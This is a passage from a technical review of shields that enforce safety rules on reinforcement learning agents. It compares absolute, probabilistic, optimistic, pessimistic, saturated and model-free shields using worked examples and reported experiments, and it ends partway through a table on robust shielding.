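Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank, using a desktop computer.

| Task | Rules | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 by 9 | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations; faster learning |
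| Grid, 15 by 9 | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations; best path found in one setting only |
| Car | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes; faster learning |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface without divers while oxygen is sufficient | Not given | No violations; no change in learning |
| Water tank | The rule above | Under 1 s | Optimal policy reached much sooner |

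In both grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In the 9 by 9 grid, an unshielded robot with the ordinary penalty for violations reached the maximum reward, as did a shielded robot that ranked three actions. An unshielded robot with a very large penalty never did. In the larger grid, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the shortest path. Robots that proposed a single action, or were penalised whenever the shield corrected them, learned longer routes. All shielded robots were equally safe, so the differences among them come entirely from how the shield and the learner exchange information.

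The car example shows that a shield may need little information. The agent's neural network processed the car's two coordinates and the sine and cosine of its heading, while the shield received only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. A warning at 60 pixels leaves ample room, because the car moves 3 pixels and turns by at most 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs about 23 pixels to turn from facing a wall to driving alongside it. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

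In Seaquest, the agent saw only pixels, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. The grid shields used an exact model of the grid. The premises of the safety proof were therefore true by design. As with WiseML, the absence of violations only confirms that the software is correct. The results on learning are more informative, because no theorem implies that a shielded agent must learn faster.

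Later experiments suggest why it often does. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone, which the shield treated as hostile, flew in the same area. The shielded drone never collided and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test on a grid with a patrolling adversary and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary. In both tasks, the hardest part is avoiding the other agent, which the shield could already do before training began.

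### How the game grows with the rule and the model

The main drawback of an exact shield is the size of the game. Bloem and colleagues measured construction time on rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Construction took 0.1 seconds for a set of rules whose automaton had 12 states, 65 seconds for one with 15 states, and 242 seconds for one with 18. It did not finish within an hour for three other sets, one of which also had only 12 states but had seven outputs instead of three. In another test, they raised the time limit in a single rule from 12 to 14 and then to 16 steps, and construction time rose from 5.4 to 38 and then to 377 seconds.

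This growth comes partly from tracking all the outputs that the circuit should have produced, which multiplies the worst-case running time by 2²ⁿ for an automaton with n states. Shields for learning agents avoid that factor, but the number of states in their games is still the number in the rule times the number in the model, and the model's number multiplies with each object added. If two water tanks shared a supply pipe, a joint shield would need about 600², or 360,000, states. Three tanks would need 216 million, and four about 130 billion.

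Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states, which falls between three and four tanks, and add that real applications may need far more. Everyday tools handle fewer states. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their software is restricted to small state spaces because it stores every state separately. They plan to replace this with a symbolic method, which represents large sets of states by formulas.

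The usual remedy is a smaller abstraction. A drone's shield does not need the temperature or the delivery address, even if they are important for the task. But choosing what to leave out takes skill, and Pranger and Könighofer say the work of building models is one of the main reasons few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. Their software generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other environments, an engineer still has to write the model in a specialised modelling language.

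For continuous quantities such as position and speed, the abstraction is usually a grid of cells, and the choice of coordinates can matter more than the number of cells. For a bouncing ball with height p and velocity v, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) replaces the height with the ball's energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2. Without air resistance, this energy stays constant between bounces, so the ball moves along a row of cells instead of curving across the grid. The tool built the shield in 5 seconds with 1,300 cells, which it can merge into 79 regions. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes such changes of coordinates as strictly necessary for many practical systems, but they require some insight into the physics, and the method does not yet find them automatically.

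A large model can also be split. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), Carr, Topcu and Bakirtzis divide the environment into submodels that share information about their states and actions, so that computers can construct the parts of the shield in parallel. This shortens construction if the environment's structure allows such a division.

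### Rules that change during the run

An ordinary shield enforces a rule that the engineer fixed in advance. But a robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each discovery adds to the rule. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) divides the robot's field of view into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games.

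Instead, they prepare only 400 shields, one for each cell, and combine the ones they need while the robot is moving. The combined shield starts with the actions that all the separate shields allow. This intersection can contain dead ends. Suppose a corridor forks, and one rule forbids the left branch while another forbids the right. Each shield lets the robot walk up to the fork, since it leaves one branch open, but at the fork no action satisfies both rules. The algorithm therefore has to remove the fork, then any state from which the robot could be forced into it, and so on, as in the original game. This search is much shorter than one that starts from scratch, because the separate shields have already excluded most of the unsafe actions. Corsi and colleagues prove that the intersection contains every safe way of controlling the robot under both rules, so the search misses none of them.

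Obstacles may also lie just beyond the robot's field of view, so the shield treats everything outside that field as unsafe. The robot therefore always has a safe way to stay inside the area it can see. If a newly discovered obstacle leaves the new shield without a safe action, the old shield stays in force until a new one can replace it. The old shield remains valid because the obstacles do not move.

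Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 for the finest. During the run, the combined shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than solving a new game each time. The simulated robot, however, acts every 0.1 seconds, and a computation of several seconds would be far too slow for a physical robot acting at that rate. The robot also sometimes got stuck, though it stayed safe. When the shield rejects a command, it chooses the nearest safe one, but Corsi and colleagues describe choosing the best replacement as an open problem.

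### Switching the shield off where the policy is safe

Some shields are quick to build but slow to run. The tank's shield only looks up an entry in a table, but a shield for continuous quantities may have to evaluate many logical formulas before each action. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this slowdown in Particle World, where an agent moves through a two-dimensional space with obstacles. They built the shield in under 3 seconds, but it made the agent 31 to 40 times slower. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of the checking had no effect.

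Even the best agents were unsafe without the shield. The researchers had trained more than 250 agents and selected the top five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a program that analyses neural networks mathematically found inputs that would make each one steer into a wall. In the later comparison, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62% without the shield and zero with it.

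The same kind of analysis then determines where the shield is needed. A sampling method first divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not. The verifier tries to prove that the policy never acts unsafely in the regions that look safe, and any region where the proof fails moves to the unsafe group. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, so that the agent can quickly check whether it is in one. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only causes unnecessary checks.

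| | Shield always on | Shield on in unverified regions |
|---|---|---|
| Particle World: share of steps with the shield on | 100% | 29–45% |
| Particle World: running time compared with no shield | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Robot navigation: share of steps with the shield on | 100% | 1–62% |
| Robot navigation: running time compared with no shield | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The analysis took about two hours for each policy in Particle World, and the shielded agent still ran at least 13 times slower than it did without a shield. For robot navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof to save time and relied on sampling alone, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. The proof also applies only to one fixed neural network. Each training update would require a new proof, so for now the method suits agents that have finished learning.

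## Limiting the probability of a violation

An absolute shield, which rules out every violation, does not account for how unlikely a chance event is, so it may block nearly everything. If a robot has a 10% chance of slipping in a random direction on every move, the shield forbids even a cell from which the robot could reach a pit only by slipping ten times in a row, which has a probability of at most one in ten billion.

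Sensors and motors that occasionally fail cause the same difficulty. Könighofer and colleagues write in their 2025 review that a model without failures is too optimistic, while assuming that failures always happen makes the model too pessimistic to be useful. The alternative is to keep the probabilities in the model and accept a small risk.

### The lowest achievable risk

For each product state s, let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of ever breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from there. If the automaton is already in its error state, V_min(s) is 1. Otherwise

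V_min(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The sum for a particular action is the risk of that action, meaning the probability of a violation if the agent takes it now and then acts as safely as possible. An algorithm called value iteration starts with 1 for error states and 0 for all others, and applies the formula repeatedly. After n rounds, it has the lowest probability of a violation within n steps.

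*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) uses a small example that can be pictured as a drone crossing three windy gaps between buildings. At each of the first two gaps, the drone can fly straight across, with a 10% chance of crashing, or go around at no risk. At the third, it has to fly straight, with the same 10% chance of crashing. V_min is therefore 0.1 at every gap. At the first gap, the total risk is 0.1 if the drone goes around and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if it flies straight, assuming it goes around the second.

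Many shields count only violations within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Without this limit, a small danger that recurs forever would eventually cause a violation with probability 1. V_min would then be 1 everywhere, and all actions would look equally bad. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

### Delta-shields and fixed thresholds

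Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the delta-shield, which compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state. It allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all of them. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. If the agent stops making progress, the shield can lower δ for a while.

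Jansen and colleagues tested this on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation and used a horizon of ten steps. Over 300 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of episodes with the shield and 4% without it. The agent loses when a ghost catches it, so even in this easiest maze the shielded agent was caught in 16% of episodes. In larger mazes, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40% with two ghosts and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts the agent never won, although the shield improved its score. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the agent from being surrounded.

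A simpler rule allows every action whose risk is below a fixed threshold. Könighofer and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%, with a horizon of 20 steps, on a delivery drone that the wind pushed off course with a probability of 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. With a threshold of 0, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned a lower reward. With the other two thresholds, it could fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned a higher reward with these thresholds than with a threshold of 0 or no shield.

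Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test in MiniGridSafe, their 2026 extension of a popular library of grid worlds. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat by chance, and other moving characters. The agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles, it slid north or south, depending on the tilt, with a probability of 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching lava. They trained agents five times with a threshold of 0.01, five times with a threshold of 0.001, and five times without a shield.

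Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava. If an agent could not steer back between slips, its risk would be roughly 10% where one slip could take it into the lava, 1% where it took two, and 0.1% where it took three. The shielded agents earned a high reward early in training and touched the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

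Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold. This is true of each action's risk, calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. But the agent may take further risks at later steps.

### How acceptable risks add up

Suppose the drone at the three gaps is allowed to crash in at most 20% of runs. At the first gap, flying straight has a risk of 0.19, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 allows it. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 also allows it, since 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. If the drone gets across, the calculation at the second gap is the same. A drone that always flies straight takes three 10% risks and crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, even though both shields allow every step.

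The excess can be much larger in longer runs. If an agent can take a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, a 1% threshold allows all of them, and the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss this problem but still prefer shields that disregard past risks. A shield that counts past risks may block an action because of a danger the agent has already survived, even though that danger has not made the agent's present situation worse. They add that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same choice, allowing any action from which the agent can still meet the threshold "when ignoring past risk".

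This is a sensible way to judge a single decision, but if an engineer has promised that at most one run in five will fail, the shield must also count the runs that failed at the first gap.

Jansen and colleagues consider a stricter alternative, which evaluates each action assuming the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. This guarantees that the probability of a violation stays within the limit, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action. If the limit for the drone were 15%, the shield would reject even going around the first gap, because the drone might then fly straight over the other two and crash with probability 19%. But a drone that always goes around when it can has a risk of only 10%.

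### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. In their framework, a shield receives the history of the run and the agent's next choice, and returns the choice that the environment will execute. A choice may be random, such as "fly straight with probability 1/2", and the history includes the probabilities of earlier choices. For a limit ν on the probability of a violation, an ideal shield would meet two requirements:

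- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent breaks the rule with probability at most ν.
- **Permissiveness:** if a policy already meets the limit without help, the shield never changes any of its choices.

For ν = 0, the absolute shield meets both. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield meets both.

Take ν = 1/2, and let the five states be a start, a left room, a right room, an exit and a pit. The first step leads to the left or the right room with probability 1/2 each. In either room, the agent can leave through the exit or jump into the pit. Three policies are enough for the proof:

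| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Probability of ending in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | jump | jump | 1 |
| B | jump | leave | 1/2 |
| C | leave | jump | 1/2 |

An ideal shield would have to change A and leave B and C alone. Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes to jump. Policies A and B have produced the same history and the same proposal, so the shield must respond to both the same way.

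1. If the shield blocks the jump, it changes policy B, which is within the limit. The shield is not permissive.
2. If the shield allows the jump, an agent with policy A already has a 1/2 probability of ending in the pit. To stay within the limit, the shield must block the jump in the right room. But there, policies A and C look the same, so the shield also changes policy C, which is within the limit. Again, it is not permissive.

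The right decision in one room depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which it never visits in that run. The missing information is about the policy, so a better model of the environment would not help. An engineer could calculate the total risk of a finished policy directly, but a shield has to work with any policy, including one still being trained.

The argument extends to other limits. For ν = 10%, let the first step lead to each room with probability 5%, straight into the pit with probability 5%, and to the exit otherwise. Jumping in one room then gives a total risk of 10%, and jumping in both gives 15%. The problem disappears only when the limit is 0, because a jump in either room then breaks it on its own, or when the limit is 1, because any behavior is then allowed.

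### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can still fully meet one of the two requirements by making an assumption about the branches the agent does not visit. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would act as safely as possible on those branches, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it would act as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. At each step, it calculates how far the risk of the agent's choice exceeds V_min, multiplies the difference by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to the total. It allows the choice if the total is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state.

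The pessimistic shield uses V_max, the highest probability of a violation under any policy. It keeps a running total, the incurred safety, of how much the agent's choices have reduced this worst-case probability. The shield allows a risky choice only if the total is at least V_max(s₀) − ν.

Heck and colleagues do both calculations for the three gaps with a limit of 0.2. V_max is 0.271 at the first gap, 0.19 at the second and 0.1 at the third. At the first gap, the agent proposes to fly straight or go around with probability 1/2 each.

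| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed later behaviour | as safe as possible | as dangerous as possible |
| Risk after the proposed choice | ½ × 0.19 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.145 | ½ × 0.271 + ½ × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
| Running total | 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 |
| Condition | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | allow | block |

After blocking the choice, the pessimistic shield makes the drone go around the first gap. This raises the incurred safety to 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which is enough for the shield to allow either action at the second gap. Even if the drone flies straight over the remaining two gaps, its total risk is 19%.

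The example with two rooms shows the weakness of each shield. Under the optimistic shield, a jump in the left room adds 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 to the incurred risk, which just meets the limit. A jump in the right room does the same in a run that leads there. The optimistic shield therefore never interferes with policy A, which always ends in the pit. The pessimistic shield blocks both jumps, including those of policies B and C.

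Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never changes a policy that is within the limit, and that the pessimistic shield keeps every policy within it. Each shield meets the other's requirement only in a weak form. The choices the optimistic shield has allowed so far in a run are always consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield interferes only while the agent's choices are consistent with some unsafe policy.

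### Saturated shields

Other shields fall between these extremes and use the whole allowance. A safe shield is saturated if leaving even one more policy unchanged would make it unsafe. For the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the jump in the left room and blocks it in the right, and another does the opposite. A third allows the agent to jump with probability up to 1/2 in each room. No saturated shield is best for every agent, so someone has to decide where the agent may take risks.

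Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof does not give a general way to compute one. Their algorithm instead approaches one step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed. It allows each choice if the worst policy the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit, and otherwise skips it. The order matters because an early choice of little value can use up allowance that a later one needs.

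The log can come from earlier runs ("offline") or grow while the agent is working ("online"). The online version updates the shield only between episodes, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. Updating during an episode would be unsafe because the shield would let Policy A through unchanged. In a run that led to the left room, the algorithm would allow the jump there because doing so still meets the limit. In a run that led to the right room, it would start from the same shield and allow that jump too, for the same reason.

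Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks with three kinds of agent and three limits. The table gives the results for the two drone delivery tasks, with a reward-seeking agent and a limit of 20%. Each cell contains the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Smaller drone task | Larger drone task |
|---|---|---|
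| None | 24.0%; all | 91.2%; all |
| Absolute | 0%; 20.7% | 0%; 16.0% |
| Delta-shield | 0%; 20.7% | 0%; 16.0% |
| Additive delta-shield | 24.0%; all | 13.9%; 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2%; all | 58.6%; 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0%; 20.7% | 0%; 16.0% |
| Built from a log (offline) | 20.0%; 65.6% | 20.0%; 74.3% |
| Built between episodes (online) | 16.0%; 53.8% | 19.7%; 73.3% |

In all four tasks, a perfectly cautious agent could avoid violations, so V_min at the start was 0. The original delta-shield multiplies an action's risk by δ and compares the result with V_min, so where V_min is 0 it blocks every risky action for any δ above 0. The additive version instead caps the difference between the action's risk and V_min. On the larger task, it allowed more than any of the safe shields and still stayed within the limit on total risk. On the smaller task, it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit.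 An engineer would have to measure the total risk afterwards to find out whether the shield had stayed within the limit.

The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed no more choices than the absolute one. The shields built from experience used most or all of the 20% and allowed three to five times as many choices as the absolute shield.

They need a lot of data, however. The offline shield had a log of a million steps, though 40,000 were nearly enough in most cases. With an agent acting at random in the smaller drone task, even a million steps gave no improvement over the absolute shield, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history, so a permission for one exact history is seldom useful again. A version that considers only the current state allowed slightly more in this case, and did best of the safe shields in several power-management tests. With the reward-seeking drones, it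 allowed far less than the version that uses the history.

The online shield added moderate computing overhead. It handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the absolute shield, and needed up to about 430 megabytes of additional memory.

### Letting the agent divide the allowance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a construction known as ProbShield, in which the agent itself decides where to spend the permitted risk. Each state s carries a number q, the safety level, which is the highest probability of a violation still permitted from there. The run starts with q equal to the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and also assigns a safety level α(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts only assignments that meet two conditions:

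- Σ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q, so the average of the new levels, weighted by probability, does not exceed the current one.
- α(s′) ≥ V_min(s′), so no state receives a level that the agent could not meet from there. A state in which the rule is broken always has level 1.

When the environment moves to s′, the new safety level is α(s′).

With a limit of 0.2 in the three-gap example, flying straight at the first gap leaves less risk for the second. The crash has level 1 and a probability of 0.1, which uses 0.1 of the limit, so the level at the second gap can be at most (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.111. Flying straight there needs a level of 0.19, so the drone may do so with a probability of at most about 12% and must otherwise go around. At that maximum, the total risk is exactly 20%. If the drone goes around the first gap instead, the level at the second can be the full 0.2, and it may fly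 straight there.

The guarantee follows by induction on the number of steps. The probability of a violation within zero steps is at most the current safety level q. If the probability within n steps is at most the safety level in every state, then the probability within n + 1 steps is at most the weighted average of the next levels, which is at most q. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever having a violation is at most the initial level. The argument does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so the limit applies to each episode during and after training.

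Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if V_min is exact, the best policy under ProbShield earns as much reward as the best policy within the limit. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because ProbShield receives information that an ordinary shield lacks. With the two rooms, the agent has to divide its allowance of 1/2 between them before the first step, for example by assigning level 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and this division shows in advance where it may jump. An existing policy outputs only actions, not these levels, so it cannot use the shield without modification.

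In practice, an algorithm computes V_min only approximately. Ordinary value iteration approaches it from below, so if it stops early, the shield could assign a state a level that no policy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a method that also gives an upper bound, and they replace V_min with that bound.

The researchers tested the shield on a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. In the grid worlds, it also earned the maximum reward or close to it. Learning was usually slightly slower than without a shield, and much slower in two tasks where the direct route passed too close to lava and the agent had to find a safer one. Two standard algorithms for constrained problems,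 including one with a Lagrange multiplier, earned considerably less reward. These low limits may have been particularly hard for them. When the researchers raised the limit to 50%, one of the two found the best policy in two simple tasks, though it still took longer than the shielded agent.

### Which methods guarantee the overall limit

| Method | Does it guarantee the limit for a whole run? | Main drawback |
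|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | yes, with a limit of 0 | may block nearly everything |
| Delta-shield or fixed threshold per action | no, it only reduces risk | risks can add up over a run |
| Optimistic shield | no, it only reduces risk | ignores risks on other branches |
| Pessimistic shield | yes | often as strict as the absolute shield |
| Saturated shield, or one built towards it | yes | needs many recorded choices |
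| ProbShield | yes | the agent must also choose safety levels |

Every "yes" depends on the model being correct, and its probabilities must also be correct for every method except the absolute shield. Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, can work with estimated probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) adapts the risk allowance to agents without a model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate.

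The limit also applies to each episode separately, so violations can still accumulate over training. To keep the chance of even one violation in 10,000 training episodes below 1%, an engineer would have to set the limit at about one in a million per episode.

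## Enforcement when the environment is unknown

A shield calculates where each action can lead, so it needs a model of the environment. But people often choose reinforcement learning because they have no such model. An agent that learns a model during training has to take dangerous actions to discover that they are dangerous, and the shield is meant to prevent those actions. The methods in this section either obtain the data for the model elsewhere or accept violations early in training.

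### A task policy, a backup policy and a risk budget

RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, trains two policies on the product states. The task policy learns to collect reward. The backup policy learns only to avoid violations, and it takes over whenever the shield rejects the task policy's action.

When the task policy proposes action a at step t, the shield estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes a now and the backup policy chooses every later action. If this risk is below a step limit εₜ, the shield allows the action. The step limits together must not exceed an overall limit ε. In an episode of T steps, each can be ε/T. In an endless run, they have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within ε, for example in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

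Recovery RL (2021) also pairs a task policy with a learned backup policy, but without a formal guarantee. As Goodall and Belardinelli describe it, the method estimates risk on the assumption that both policies will keep acting in turn. It may therefore block an action because of what the task policy might do later, even if the backup policy could still keep the agent safe. In RECREG, the risk estimate depends only on the backup policy, so the task policy is allowed more actions as the backup policy improves.

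Goodall and Belardinelli give two conditions under which the shielded agent breaks the rule with probability at most ε, whatever the task policy does. The backup policy alone must have a risk below ε from every initial state, and the step limits must add up to at most ε. However, the proof has a gap, because it adds up the limits for the steps at which the task policy acts but leaves out the risks that the agent runs between those steps, while the backup policy acts.

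Suppose ε is 5% and an episode has 100 steps, so each step's limit is 0.05%. The first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4%, and after that the backup policy can avoid all danger. The backup policy makes the first move, and if the agent survives, the task policy can take a risk of almost 0.05% at each of the other 99 steps. The total risk is about 8.6%, even though both conditions hold. To stay within ε, the step limits should add up to at most ε minus the backup policy's risk at the start. If that risk is zero, the original conditions are enough.

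Equal shares can also be wasteful. At the three windy gaps, the drone has an overall limit of 20% and therefore 6.7% per step. Even going around the first gap has a risk of 10%, because of the unavoidable third gap, so the shield rejects everything the task policy proposes and half of the 20% goes unused. In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli keep a running budget instead. They subtract only the immediate risk of each action and divide the remainder by the probability of surviving the step. The drone can then fly straight across the first gap. As under ProbShield, this leaves 11.1%, which is enough for the third gap but not for flying straight at the second.

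The running budget works when harm immediately follows an action. But suppose an action has a 19% chance of taking a car past the point where it can still brake before a cliff. The crash would come seconds later, so the immediate risk is zero and the budget stays at 20%. If the car can still brake, it can take the same risk again, and after two such actions the total risk is 34%. The proof does not cover the running budget, because the budget's step limits can add up to more than ε.

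### Three levels of knowledge

If the engineer knows the transition probabilities, RECREG computes the backup policy and the risk of every action before training, even if the rewards are unknown. The safety limit then applies from the first training step, subject to the correction above.

The other two modes look only H steps ahead, so they also assume that if an action's total risk reaches the step limit, its risk within H steps does too. For the car at the cliff, 40 steps would be enough. For a submarine, H has to cover the time until its oxygen runs out. A small danger that recurs forever can violate this assumption, because the risk may take more than H steps to reach the limit.

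In the model-based mode, RECREG counts how often each action led from each state to each next state and uses the frequencies as estimated probabilities. It then computes the H-step risk exactly or by simulating many runs. Let ε′ be the error the engineer tolerates in this risk. The guarantee requires that, for every state and action, half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities is at most ε′/H. To allow for the error, the shield passes an action only if its estimated risk is at most εₜ − ε′, so ε′ has to be smaller than the step limit εₜ.

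The model-free mode stores a table of risks and updates it after every step. The risk within i steps is 1 if the next state breaks the rule, and otherwise the estimated risk within i − 1 steps from that state. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that these estimates converge and that the final policy meets the limit, provided that the agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often and the learning rates shrink suitably. The proof does not bound the number of violations before convergence.

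### The price of an accurate model

For the model-based mode, the number of visits that each state–action pair needs is of the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability that the estimates are too inaccurate. With a horizon of 20, a tolerance of 0.01 and 100 states, the first two factors give 2,000² × 100 = 4 × 10⁸ visits, before the logarithm and the constant. With five actions there are 500 pairs, so the agent would need at least 2 × 10¹¹ steps. At 1,000 steps per second, roughly the speed of this mode in a grid with 400 cells, that is more than six years.

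A tolerance of 0.01 is also loose. If an engineer divides a 5% limit equally among 400 steps, each step gets 0.0125%, and ε′ has to be even smaller. The number of visits per pair then exceeds 2.5 × 10¹². This is a worst-case bound. Many environments need far less data, but an engineer who relies on the guarantee cannot assume theirs is one of them.

The theorem requires hundreds of millions of tries of every action in every state, including "forward" in front of water, but does not show how the agent can make them safely. A working shield would prevent the unsafe tries, so the guarantee can start only after someone has collected the data another way, such as in a simulator. The convergence proofs for the model-free mode and for ordinary Q-learning have the same problem.

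Confidence in the guarantee also falls as the run gets longer. If the shield's check fails with probability δₜ at step t, the guarantee for the whole run holds with probability at least 1 − Σδₜ. Goodall and Belardinelli list a δₜ of 0.0001 for their experiments in small environments. With that value, the lower bound is 96% after 400 steps and 0% after 10,000.

Part of this loss is avoidable. If a fixed model is accurate at one step, it is accurate at all of them, so its possible failure counts only once. Checks by simulation can fail at every step, but the engineer can make δₜ shrink over time, because the number of simulated runs required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δₜ. For the listed tolerance of 0.0005, the formula in the proof requires about 79 million simulated runs per check, but the experiments used 8,124. The results below therefore show how well RECREG works with much less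 computation than its guarantee requires.

### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli ran nine tests ten times each and measured safety over the last 100 training episodes, so the figures exclude earlier violations. The table covers the four tests in which they also ran ProbShield and the version with known probabilities. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes, then the average return.

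| Test (required safety) | RECREG, known probabilities | RECREG, estimated model | RECREG, no model | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming (96%) | 95.1%; −21.4 | 98.5%; −22.9 | 96.1%; −21.7 | 99.0%; −26.0 |
| Bridge over lava (95%) | 100%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 97.8%; 0.93 |
| Grid with bombs and medics (99%) | 99.7%; 26.3 | 99.6%; 23.2 | 97.9%; 26.5 | 98.5%; 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man (99%) | 99.7%; 1.00 | 98.4%; 0.06 | 89.4%; 0.91 | 99.3%; 0.97 |

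The benefit of a correct model is clearest in Pac-Man, which has 8,124 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food and must avoid a ghost. With known probabilities, it nearly always did both. With an estimated model, it avoided the ghost but hardly ever got the food. Without a model, it usually got the food, and it avoided the ghost in about 90% of episodes, compared with only 40% for ordinary Q-learning.

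In the other five tests, the two modes that learn were safe in 96.7% to 99.6% of episodes, against requirements of 95% to 99%. The largest shortfall was 2.3 percentage points. The paper gives both 99% and 97.5% as the requirement for the larger bomb grid. Three standard algorithms for constrained problems were often safe too, but at the bridge they never reached the goal.

RECREG with known probabilities earned more reward than ProbShield in all four tests. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger action space, since its agent has to choose a safety level for every possible next state. However, the learning algorithms also differed, with RECREG using a table of Q-values and ProbShield a neural network. In theory ProbShield has the advantage, because its best policy is optimal under the overall limit, while RECREG's is optimal only under the step limits.

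### Planning for the worst plausible probabilities

An estimated model can be wrong in the dangerous direction. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with a confidence interval and build a shield for the worst values inside the intervals. The result is a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities after the agent has picked its action. The lowest achievable risk in a product state becomes

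V(s) = minimum over actions a of [maximum over plausible P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)],

with V = 1 where the rule is already broken. The shield then works like ProbShield, except that the agent's division of its allowance has to be affordable under the worst plausible probabilities.

The example of the drone at the three gaps shows the effect of more data. Suppose one in ten test crossings at each gap ended in a crash, and the limit is again 20%. The table uses 95% intervals for a single probability.

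| Test crossings per gap | Plausible crash probability | Worst-case risk if the drone goes around | Worst-case risk if it flies straight at the first gap | What the shield allows there |
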